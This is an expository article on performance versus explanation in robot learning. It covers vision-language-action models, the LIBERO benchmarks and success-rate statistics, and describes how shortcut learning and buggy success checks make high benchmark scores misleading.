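# Explanation and Performance as Goals in Robot Learning and Machine Learning

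## What performance and explanation mean for a learned system

Robot learning is a branch of machine learning in which robots learn skills from data rather than relying on hand-written programs. Researchers mostly compare these systems by performance, which usually means how often a robot completes a set task. Another goal is explanation, an account of why the robot behaves as it does. A system can perform well even when there is almost no explanation for its behavior, and how much that matters is still debated.

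In one widely used set of simulated tasks, which *TGRPO* (2025) lists, a robot arm receives instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran a system named OpenVLA-OFT 250 times on ten tasks of this kind, and it succeeded in 99.2% of the attempts. This excellent score is consistent with two different accounts of how the network works. The network may locate the soup in the camera image and steer the gripper there, or it may repeat a movement toward the spot where the soup stood during training, which succeeds because the soup is still there.

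The score can't distinguish the two accounts, because the test scenes are close copies of the training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instruction, objects, background and rule for success all stay the same, and only the starting positions shift slightly. Both accounts therefore predict that the robot will put the soup in the basket. Distinguishing them requires changing the scene. When Grant and colleagues moved the basket five centimetres, one such system put the soup on the floor. But even a failure can be ambiguous. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an arm that returns to an object's old place might be following the look of the whole scene or the words of the instruction, since both were paired with that place in training.

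### How a robot learns a policy

The learned part of such a robot is its policy, the function that turns what the robot observes into actions. For the grocery arm, the observations are typically camera images, the written instruction and readings of the arm's position, and the output is a short sequence of future movements. The network that computes this is now often a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works and describes the usual method, in which developers take a network already trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output robot actions.

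That further training usually starts with imitation. The grocery tasks belong to LIBERO, a benchmark by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, who had human experts steer the simulated arm with a 3D mouse and recorded 50 demonstrations of every task. Each moment of a demonstration pairs what the cameras showed with what the person did next. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the person's action becomes more probable given the same view and the same instruction. In the notation of *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026), slightly simplified, the aim is

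$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)\right]$$

Here *D* is the collection of demonstrations, *o* the observation, *ℓ* the instruction, *a* the actions the person took, *θ* the weights, and *π* the probability the policy assigns to those actions. The expression has no term for soup, so any weights that make those actions probable satisfy the objective, whether the policy relies on the tin's label or on its usual spot on the table.

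Reinforcement learning puts a reward in the demonstrator's place. In the standard set-up, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lays out, a system in some state takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the reward. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

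where *r* is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. The obvious reward for the grocery task is one when the soup is in the basket and zero otherwise. An arm that starts out with random movements would almost never collect it, and Liu and colleagues give the difficulty of such sparse rewards as their reason for using demonstrations.

Developers therefore tend to combine the two, starting with imitation and then adding trial and error. *VLA-RL* (2025) reports a gain of 4.5% on LIBERO from adding reinforcement learning to a model that had learned from demonstrations. Kadam and Parsa describe a larger effort, RECAP, which trains a robot on demonstrations, its own attempts and experts' corrections. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled throughput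 and roughly halved the failure rate. But neither the reward nor the demonstrations determine how the robot does the task.

The result is a file of numbers, between three and seven billion of them in most recent VLAs. Grant and colleagues contrast this with traditional robotics, where engineers can inspect the kinematics (the geometry that links joint angles to the position of the hand) and the control model. If a conventional arm misses the basket, an engineer can work through the equations and look for the faulty one. Engineers can also inspect the weights of an openly released VLA, but this doesn't help much, because none of the numbers corresponds to "find the soup", and the numbers used to move the arm toward the soup are also used to move it toward the milk.

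### Performance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their systems. LIBERO is a benchmark of 130 tasks. Its designers meant it for studying how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next, and VLA developers later adopted it as their general benchmark. Each task's goal is made up of conditions that software can check, such as In(A, B), which is true when object A is inside object B. The simulation stops once all the conditions hold.

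*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) describes a test of 50 attempts at each task, with different random seeds, in which an attempt that runs out of time counts as a failure. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the goal. It estimates the probability, as Zhou and colleagues define it, that the policy reaches a successful state within a fixed number of steps. For the grocery arm, the rule checks only where the soup ends up, so the route the soup took and the reason the arm moved as it did do not affect the success rate.

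Success rate is the most common measure of performance. Others include throughput and the delay before the robot acts. Success rate on deliberately altered scenes is a more demanding measure of performance, but it is not an explanation, because an arm could succeed 99% of the time across a thousand rearranged kitchens without anyone knowing how.

### Explanation

An explanation of a learned system gives a reason for its behavior that lets us predict what it will do in cases nobody has yet observed. Suppose a robot arm picks up a tin of soup when instructed to. One possible explanation is that the arm goes to where the soup stood in training, which predicts that it will miss if someone moves the tin. Another is that the arm goes to the object named in the instruction, which predicts that it will still reach the tin. "The arm moved left and closed its gripper" is accurate, but it isn't an explanation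 because no prediction follows from it.

Interpretability is the study of how to obtain such accounts, often from a network's internal computation. Researchers use the terms differently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, distinguish explainability, which covers what a robot does, how it does it and why, from transparency, which mostly covers the what and the how and leaves people to infer the why.

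A more useful distinction, which Jacovi and Goldberg insist on, is between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation describes the process that actually produced the behaviour, while a plausible one convinces people. Suppose the grocery robot had a speech module that announced "I am reaching for the soup because you asked for soup". Most listeners would accept that explanation, but if the weights in fact send the arm to a fixed point on the table, it is unfaithful. Listeners would then be worse off than with no explanation, because they would expect the arm to follow the tin if it moved. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the same worry about deceived users and adds that plausibility varies with a user's knowledge and biases.

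Plausibility is also much easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can ask people to judge it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so tests of faithfulness must rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions.

Explanations also differ in whether they are added after training or built into the system. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, for a system that wasn't designed to give one. For instance, a researcher might train a small decision tree to copy a network's choices and then read the tree. A system that is interpretable by design needs no such copy, because the policy that makes the decisions is itself a readable tree, list of rules or equation. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers on reinforcement learning, counts 54 that build a readable policy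 directly and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque one.

A copy may match the original's choices for different reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against accepting without evidence that a system is interpretable by design. For example, a network's attention mechanism weights some parts of its input more than others. Researchers once considered attention inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the network's reasoning.

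### What an explanation is about, and who needs it

An explanation of a learned policy can address a single action or the policy's general behaviour. To explain why the gripper closed at a particular moment, one might point to the region of the camera image that made the difference. An explanation of general behaviour would cover whether the arm follows named objects at all, and under what conditions it stops doing so. Saulières sorts the literature along these lines, with a category in between for a particular sequence of actions. A correct explanation of one action may still give little idea of how the arm will behave in future.

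Researchers also want to know why a training method works. The usual way to find out is to train again with one ingredient missing and compare the results. Kadam and Parsa report such a comparison for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Data from other robots and other environments mattered for performance in homes the robot had never seen, while web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects. These findings are useful for planning the next training run, but they don't explain why a particular π0.5 robot dropped a plate.

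A robot's operator and a researcher need different explanations. A researcher may want a detailed account of a network's internals, has weeks to study it, and can use it for debugging. An operator standing beside a robot arm needs to know what it is about to do in time to stop it. With the operator in mind, Wulff and colleagues argue that people working with a robot can lose trust in it if they cannot tell what it will do until it acts.

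A system can also affect people who never use it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. The judge is the user, but the defendant bears the consequences and would need a faithful explanation to contest them. According to a minimum standard cited in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a good explanation should be relatively faithful to the model, understandable to the user, and useful for the user's purposes. Checking the last two requirements depends on knowing who the user is.

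### Three readings of explanation as a co-equal goal

The proposal that explanation should be as important a goal as performance can apply to how systems are built, how research is judged, or whether a system may be used. Each has different requirements, and an argument for one does not automatically support the others.

Treating explanation and performance as joint design goals means aiming from the start for a robot that can both do a task and explain what it does. Wulff and colleagues criticize robotics research for concentrating on success rates and rarely considering transparency during training. They trained a single model both to move a robot arm's pointer across a board and to state its next step in a sentence. Adding explanations took extra work, including nearly 400,000 captions describing what the arm was doing. A developer who adopted both goals would also need to measure the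 explanations separately and decide what to give up if the goals conflict, although movements and sentences improved together in many of Wulff and colleagues' comparisons. Explanations are hard to measure. Wulff and colleagues scored each sentence by its overlap with the caption in the dataset, but a sentence could match the caption well even if it had nothing to do with what moved the arm.

As a standard for research, the goal applies to papers, and reviewers, editors and funders would have to act on it. A paper that reported a record success rate without explaining the gain would count as incomplete, and explaining an existing policy would count as a full contribution even if the policy's performance did not improve. Authors would have to run more controlled comparisons. According to Kadam and Parsa, new VLA architectures usually arrive together with new data and new training schedules,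 which makes it hard to attribute a gain to any one of them. Reviewers would also need an agreed way to grade explanations, which is much harder than measuring a success rate.

Explanation can be a condition of use, which a regulator, a hospital or a factory owner requires before letting a robot run. Whoever writes the condition has to specify what must be explained (each action, say, or the policy's general behaviour), to whom, how faithful the explanation must be, and who checks it. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a strictly faithful explanation of a modern network will probably never be found, and they want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. If they are right, a rule that required perfect faithfulness would exclude every robot that runs on such a network, so a workable rule needs a lower threshold.

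A person can accept one of these readings and reject another. A laboratory could meet the research standard by publishing a careful account of how an opaque policy works, with no intention of building a readable one. A regulator could accept a well-tested post-hoc explanation of a robot whose designers never considered how to explain it.

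## Why benchmarks reward performance over understanding

Machine learning adopted benchmarks to deal with claims that nobody could check. After early promises about artificial intelligence failed and governments cut its funding, staff at DARPA, the US defence research agency, had to work out whether researchers had made any progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the Common Task Framework, which they settled on in the late 1980s. Researchers gave up grand claims about general intelligence and competed on specific problems, with an agreed way of scoring each.

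*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits the benchmarking framework largely to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. It was a response to an influential complaint that the field was "being deceived by the glamour" of theory when it should have been looking at actual performance. The preference for performance therefore began as a deliberate defence against attractive explanations that didn't work.

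The statistician David Donoho, quoted by the research-computing organisation 2i2c, says a modern challenge has a public dataset, a numerical measure of performance, competitors trying to outscore one another, and a public leaderboard. Some challenges also have a secret test set. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends this arrangement as a safeguard against faulty results, because impartial third parties prepare the data and run the evaluation. A model that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on the secret test set.

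Donoho thinks these habits explain much of what AI has achieved. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) he attributes the field's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", meaning that researchers share data, code and challenges so freely that anyone can rerun and improve on a result. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* repeats an earlier version of the argument, that decades of common tasks led to Google Translate and voice recognition on phones. It's hard to say how much benchmarks contributed, since computing power and datasets also grew enormously over those decades. But fields without common tasks seem to have the problems one would expect. One example is scientific machine learning, which applies these methods to problems in physics and engineering. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes reporting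 bias, inconsistent evaluation and weak baselines in that field, where a weak baseline is a poor competitor that makes a new method look good.

### From a shared score to an incentive

Suppose two laboratories train policies on LIBERO, and one reports a success rate of 97% and the other 98%. Because they used the same tasks and scoring rule, anyone can rank the laboratories by these numbers. A reviewer with many submissions can do this in seconds without knowing much about either network. A funder can too, which is why DARPA wanted common tasks.

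The ranking then starts to affect careers. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, note that some reviewers regard a "state-of-the-art" result, one that beats every earlier system, as a noteworthy or even necessary contribution. A researcher who knows this will probably look for a gain that improves their ranking. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson, who argue that if only record accuracy leads to prestigious publications, the safest choice is to make small improvements to methods that already work. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) adds that the process reinforces itself, because each round of performance-centred papers influences what other researchers work on next. Even *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which recommends common tasks, warns that communities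 that adopt them can end up optimising one accuracy metric and neglecting everything else.

Benchmarks can reward performance over understanding even when researchers value understanding, because scores are easier to compare than explanations. Suppose a third laboratory submits a paper claiming that LIBERO policies steer toward remembered locations and ignore the objects. A reviewer would have to check whether the altered scenes can distinguish this behavior from responding to the objects, whether another explanation predicts the same failures, and whether the result would hold for a different network. That takes expertise and perhaps new experiments. Even then, the reviewer would have no agreed scale for comparing the explanation with last year's.

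According to *Frictionless reproducibility* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, machine learning has put a lot of work into validating estimates of predictive performance, for instance by testing on data held back from training. The post adds that fields that use statistical models to generate explanations, such as the social sciences, have put less emphasis on this kind of check.

Compared with an explanation, a benchmark score mostly saves effort for the reader. Producing a trustworthy score can take a lot of computation, as Jordan and colleagues argued in 2024 about reinforcement learning, and on a physical robot it can take days of trials. But the reviewer sees only the final number and can't tell from a score of 98% whether it was measured carefully.

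### Values in influential machine learning papers

Birhane and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure what the field rewards. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and marked every sentence that presented a property of the work as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, added new values as they found them, and finished with more than 3,500 annotated sentences and 59 values.

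Performance, a category that included accuracy and state-of-the-art results, appeared in 96% of the papers. It was followed by generalization (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). Generalization was in practice another form of performance, because papers usually demonstrated it with good scores on several datasets. Most of the papers (68%) mentioned no societal need that the work might serve.

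These figures are good evidence that performance is close to compulsory in influential papers, but weaker evidence that it displaces understanding. One paper could count toward many values, so the 96% counted under performance could also count under others. "Understanding (for researchers)" was one of the values on the list, and the team labelled one sentence about robustness to mislabelled data as both understanding and performance. Another sentence that they labelled as performance says it is worth examining why a method works so well.

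Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because these reflect and shape what the community values, so the percentages do not describe the average paper. Judging which values a paper expresses is also partly subjective. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on individual papers, although they agreed much more closely on which values were most common overall. The newest papers in the sample are from 2019.

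### Atari scores and reinforcement learning

Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that work on performance crowds out work on understanding. Most of the paper's examples come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark of about 60 Atari video games that became famous in 2015, when a system named DQN learned to play arcade games at superhuman levels. Some newer systems beat the human reference score, set by the games tester in the original DQN study, after less than two hours of play.

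As gains became harder to obtain, many researchers came to see the Atari games as used up, and so had a reason to move to benchmarks where gains are easier to show. Castro thinks this is a mistake, because the purpose of the research was always to find methods that work on other problems, not to produce good Atari players. To find such methods, researchers need to know how and why an agent (the system that learns by acting) behaves as it does. Castro notes that most real-world uses of reinforcement learning have still needed a team of experts to make them work. A benchmark on which all systems do well is useless for ranking them, but it may be a good place to start trying to understand them, since researchers already know its games well.

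Castro tested how much a score depends on settings that have little to do with an algorithm's mathematics. One is frame skip, the number of game frames for which the software repeats each action before the agent can choose again. Another, frame stacking, determines how many recent frames the agent sees at once. The benchmark's designers originally used a frame skip of five, and DQN's developers changed it to four, which is now standard. Castro trained DQN with different values of both settings on five games, with five independent runs each, and found that these settings could change its performance considerably.

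The set of available actions also matters. An Atari joystick can send 18 signals, but many games ignore some of them. In Phoenix, for example, three leftward signals do the same thing, so most software gives the agent a shorter list of eight actions. Castro found that switching between the full and shortened lists could greatly change DQN's scores.

The treatment of lost lives could also affect scores. In games that give the player several lives, the software can end the training episode when the agent loses one, or wait until the game is over. Two popular software libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium, wait by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 end the episode. Two laboratories could therefore run DQN on the same game with their libraries' default settings and report quite different scores without either making a mistake. Someone who compared one laboratory's DQN with the other's new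 algorithm might credit the algorithm with a gain that came from the library.

Castro also compared DQN with Rainbow, a later system that combines several improvements to it, by calculating a standard summary of human-relative scores over different subsets of the games. The ranking could change dramatically with the subset. This matters because researchers often test on only some of the games to save computing time, and they don't all choose the same ones. Tuning can also reverse a ranking. Castro cites the case of SimPLe, a method whose developers claimed that it beat Rainbow when both had little training data. Van Hasselt and colleagues later showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was much stronger.

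These experiments strongly suggest that ranking higher is poor evidence that an algorithm is better in general. They don't measure how researchers divide their time, so the claim that pursuing performance leaves them less time for understanding still depends on Castro's argument about incentives.

Castro makes six recommendations:

- State exactly how the benchmark's software corresponds to the mathematical problem, including settings such as frame skip.
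- Report the discount factor (the *γ* that makes later rewards count for less) used in training and the one used in evaluation, and keep the evaluation value the same for every algorithm compared.
- State how long the experiments ran and why that length suits the question.
- Tune algorithms on one set of games and compare them on another.
- Rely less on scores averaged over many games, and analyse each game separately.
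- Prefer benchmarks that researchers understand well, that are diverse and easy to extend, and that nobody designed with a particular algorithm in mind.

Most of these recommendations would make scores more trustworthy without explaining them. The advice to look at individual games could also help explain them. Castro wants researchers to stop claiming superiority and test hypotheses about which games show a gain, whether those games have something in common, and whether the gain survives a change of settings. If researchers found that a method helps only in games where rewards are rare, they could predict how it will do on a game nobody has tried, which they can't do from an average over 60 games.

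### Success rates on physical robots

Robot learning adopted many of these habits. *Back to Reality for Imitation Learning* (Johns, 2021) argues that the field grew out of machine learning and kept its measures, such as how much data a method needs, although the time people spend teaching the robot would be a more realistic measure. Of 19 imitation learning papers at the field's main conference in 2020, none reported how success varied with time, and eight had no experiments on a real robot.

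Three years later, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) published the most detailed critique of the success rate itself, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*. They object that papers commonly report a percentage with little or no information about the number of attempts, the starting conditions, what counted as success, or how the robot failed. Even the definition of success can be unclear. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two called it a failure and the third called it a success.

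Their own tests, mostly at the Toyota Research Institute, show what a success rate leaves out. In one, two policies had to pick up an energy bar and put it on a tray. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and policy B in 14 of 20, which is far too close to say that either is better. But in six of its seven failures, A couldn't grasp the bar or hold on to it. B picked up the bar every time, and in all six of its failures it put the bar in the wrong place or moved away from the tray. An engineer would fix these two policies differently. The failure counts don't show why B misplaced the bar, but they give a researcher something specific to explain.

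Another test shows how easily a success rate can change. A policy for folding shirts had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same policy failed in all eight attempts from the same arrangements. The team could recognise this as an effect of the surroundings only because they had recorded the arrangements and could reproduce them.

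The number of attempts matters as much as the conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend estimating a range of plausible success probabilities. If one starts by treating every probability *p* between zero and one as equally likely, then after *s* successes in *n* attempts the updated distribution is

$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(s+1,\; n-s+1)$$

which gets narrower as *n* grows. In a pancake-flipping task, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. That is 83% against 65%, yet the calculation still left an 11% chance that the second policy was really the better one. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, the first policy would have been clearly ahead.

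Their other recommendations are mostly about procedure. Researchers should write down the success criteria in advance and have someone else judge the attempts. They should alternate between policies within a session, without the judge knowing which is running, and match the starting conditions by overlaying camera images. The paper should give counts as well as percentages, record which steps of the task the robot completed, and describe common and surprising failures. Steps matter because the overall success rate doesn't show how much of the task the robot can do. For example, a third pancake policy finished the whole task in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it flipped the pancake in all 23.

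### How far reporting has changed

Rigorous statistical evaluation had not spread very far in robot learning by 2025. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) looked at 13 prominent papers on real-robot policies from 2023 to 2025. Most used 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none gave confidence intervals or a paired statistical test. This evidence is imperfect, because Arkhangelskiy selected the papers and works for a company that offers its own benchmark as a remedy, and because more than half of the papers came out before Kress-Gazit and colleagues published theirs. Still, the later papers, including those on the VLAs π0.5 and GR00T N1, were no better in this respect. The exception he names is a 2025 study from the Toyota Research Institute, where most of Kress-Gazit's co-authors work. It used blind comparisons with 50 real attempts per condition and reported full distributions for its success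 rates.

Ten or twenty attempts are too few for most comparisons. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error on a success rate *p* after *n* attempts is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robot that succeeds half the time, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 attempts and about 10 points with 100. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, gives nearly the same figures and recommends at least 100 attempts before drawing conclusions about a single task. Even a robot that succeeds in all 20 attempts might have a true success rate as low as 83.2%, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

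Some recent papers do much better. *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026) states its time limits, counts a half-finished task as a failure, and runs a significance test on each comparison. As a result, it treats apparent drops in performance from extra training data as noise. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) plots the kind of distribution that Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend.

Other papers have only partly changed their reporting. *NoTVLA* (2025) acknowledges that its 20 real-robot attempts per task leave wide uncertainty, but omits the intervals "to keep the reporting compact". *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports 2,000 attempts for its controlled LIBERO tests and repeats some of its training runs three times, but for other results it gives a total success rate without the number of attempts. These individual papers can't establish how common good reporting is now.

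The change has been slow partly because testing robots takes many attempts, and better measures could reduce the number needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a method that scores how far the robot got in each attempt. The method needed only 18 attempts to establish a difference that would take 80 using successes and failures alone. Researchers can also learn more from partial scores about where a robot goes wrong.

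Recording the conditions of each attempt can also hint at why a policy fails. When Arkhangelskiy tested GR00T N1.6 on moving objects between bins, it completed 57.8% of the work when the outside camera was on the same side as the destination bin, and 35.6% when the camera was on the opposite side, where the other bin partly blocked its view. He takes this as a sign that the policy relies heavily on that camera. The other three policies lost about 3 to 6 percentage points from the same change.

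## What a high score leaves unknown

Many different policies can have the same success rate. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several accounts equally well. Running more attempts narrows the margin of error around the success rate, but it can't distinguish between policies with the same rate.

### Two policies and one can

Suppose a can stood at the same spot on the table in every demonstration. Policy A has learned to go to the can, and policy B has learned to go to the spot. As long as the can stays there, both reach it every time. Bayes' rule gives the effect of such results on our confidence in each policy:

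$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{results})}{P(B \mid \text{results})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{results} \mid A)}{P(\text{results} \mid B)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the odds before the test, and the second compares how probable the results are under each policy. If both policies always succeed, the second ratio is 1, so 250 successes leave the odds unchanged. The odds also stay the same if the gripper slips 1% of the time under either policy, because every success multiplies them by 0.99/0.99 and every failure by 0.01/0.01.

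If neither policy ever made a mistake, one attempt with the can moved 28 centimetres would show whether we had A or B. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) provides more realistic error rates. It tested two robot policies in simulation with the target object at various distances from its usual place. At 28 centimetres along one axis, the paper's own policy succeeded in 86.5% of 200 attempts and an older one, π0.5, in 10.5%. If A and B had these success rates, each success would multiply the odds in favour of A by about 8.2 (0.865/0.105), and each failure would divide them by about 6.6 (0.895/0.135). Starting from even odds, three successes would make A about 560 times as probable as B, while three failures would make B about 290 times as probable as A. Two successes and a failure would make A only about ten times as probable as B, so we would want a few more attempts.

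The size of the change matters a great deal. At 7 centimetres the two policies succeeded in 98% and 91% of attempts, so a success multiplies the odds in favour of A by less than 1.08. At those rates, reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take more than a hundred attempts on average, even if A were the true policy.

The calculation also compares only the policies that someone thought of. Another policy, C, might go to whatever object is near the usual spot and follow it if it moves a little. C would pass a test that shifted the can slightly, and would fail only if the can traded places with another object.

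### Shortcuts in LIBERO

The spot on the table is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training and testing but fails when conditions change. Shortcuts are an old problem in machine learning. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier examples. In a benchmark of questions about images, a model could answer 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a" correctly by always answering yes. Some image classifiers recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

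To look for shortcuts in LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues built a small policy that receives a task number in place of the instruction and looks up what it learned under that number. It scored between 98.8% and 100% on three of LIBERO's four main suites (groups of ten tasks), within one percentage point of the best published results. On the suite of longer tasks it scored 92.4%, against a best result of 98.8%. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team tuned the policy for each suite and reported its best checkpoint. But they show that a policy can score high on LIBERO without understanding language. As the team points out, they don't show that high-scoring VLAs lack that ability.

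Fresh test scenes of the same kind don't help either. When the team drew new starting positions from LIBERO's own generator and ran 10,000 attempts per policy, the success rates of three policies changed by less than a percentage point. Using these new positions was equivalent to running more attempts with the can in its usual spot. The result was different on CALVIN, a benchmark that counts how many of five consecutive tasks a robot completes. Its usual test fixes the starting positions of some blocks, although they vary in training. When the team varied them within the training range, the average number of tasks completed by a policy named X-VLA fell from 4.17 to 3.14.

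### Moving the objects and changing the instructions

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues altered LIBERO by changing one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested three VLAs that score above 90% on the original tasks. According to leaderboard figures that Singh and Kanjilal compiled, OpenVLA averaged 95% when only appearance or wording changed and 0% when positions or tasks changed. π0 averaged 90% and 0%, and π0.5 averaged 96% and 11%.

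The LIBERO-PRO paper describes this as a collapse to 0.0%, which is accurate for many of the tests but not all. π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts when objects swapped positions in the Goal suite. The paper also claims the models are severely sensitive to rewording, which the leaderboard figures contradict.

In one test, a robot asked to pick up the salad dressing grasped a tin of alphabet soup that had been put in the bottle's place. When nothing was put there, it closed its gripper on air. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in a single instruction.

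LIBERO-Plus, a separate benchmark by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), applies seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models they tested.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Instruction wording | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
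| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Not all of these drops help to decide between policies A and B. A policy that looks for the can might still miss it after the camera moves, because the same position on the table now appears elsewhere in the image. The camera result therefore shows that the models are fragile, but not what they learned.

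The layout test, which Fei and colleagues split into two parts, is more informative. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene made little difference to several models, including π0, but moving the target object made a large difference. These models could evidently handle clutter while still depending on the target's position.

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with blank instructions. It did about as well on the Object suite as it did with real ones, and its score dropped significantly only on the suite of longer tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the training demonstrations had always picked up alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. Their conclusion that models tend to ignore language completely seems too strong as a general claim, since rewording the instructions lowered π0's score by 33 percentage points.

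### What the robots did instead

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, made targeted changes to scenes and instructions and labelled what the robot did in 381 attempts by π0.5. The robot carried out the original task in 52% of attempts and another task from its training in 15%, and in a few it mixed the two. It followed the changed requirement, or nearly did, in 27%, and showed no coherent movement in 4%. The labels depend on human judgement, but a second annotator who checked 117 of the attempts mostly agreed about which ones followed a familiar behaviour.

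These results suggest that the policy doesn't ignore instructions, because a new instruction sometimes led it to perform a different familiar task. They also suggest that it doesn't steer to fixed coordinates, because the arm followed a target that had moved 10 centimetres. In the most revealing test, objects traded places and then shifted slightly. In all nine attempts, the robot followed the shifted object that had taken the named object's usual place instead of the named object itself, as policy C would. The team's experiments on the network's internal activations also suggest that the instruction selects a familiar movement and vision then adjusts it.

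LIBERO's demonstrations allow this because the instruction alone nearly always identifies the task. In most suites the scene alone does too. Chen, Hou and colleagues write this as

$$H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0, \qquad H(T \mid s) \approx 0$$

where *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about the task *T* once the policy knows the instruction *ℓ* or the scene *s*. A policy can therefore fit the demonstrations without learning to combine the two. More demonstrations of the same kind don't remove the ambiguity. When the team trained on between 25% and 100% of the original data, success with swapped objects or new tasks always stayed at least 34 points below success on the normal tests.

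### Faults in the benchmarks

A fault in the benchmark caused some of the failures on LIBERO-PRO. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster and Better?* that the benchmark's software took the instruction from a filename that stayed the same when the task changed. In one test, the instruction was to turn on the stove, but success required the stove to be off. With the correct instructions, π0.5's success rate on changed tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2% in the Spatial suite, from 0% to 10.6% in the Object suite, and from 8.6% to 20% in the Goal suite.

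The same repairs raised π0.5's success with moved objects by at most five points in the three suites tested. The evidence that policies depend on familiar positions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can't follow a new instruction.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues discovered the fault while investigating why some methods that speed up a VLA by approximating its computations also, oddly, seemed to make it more successful. They plotted the paths of the robot and the objects against the region where the software counts a success, then audited seven benchmarks and found 22 bugs and four design limitations.

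Some success checks rejected good attempts. In one RoboTwin benchmark task, the instruction was to put a shoe on a mat, but the check also required the toe to point a particular way. Removing that requirement raised the original policy's success rate from 65% to 74% and a faster version's from 68% to 69%, which reversed their ranking.

Other checks accepted bad attempts. One robot was supposed to pick up bottles and drop them in a bin. It knocked one off the table instead, and the bottle rolled into the region that counted as the bin. After the team required the gripper to have been above the bin just before the bottle fell, this policy's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%. In one task from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the starting point and destination could be the same counter, so the robot could succeed without moving. Once the team excluded those cases, π0.5's success rate fell from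 20% to 0%.

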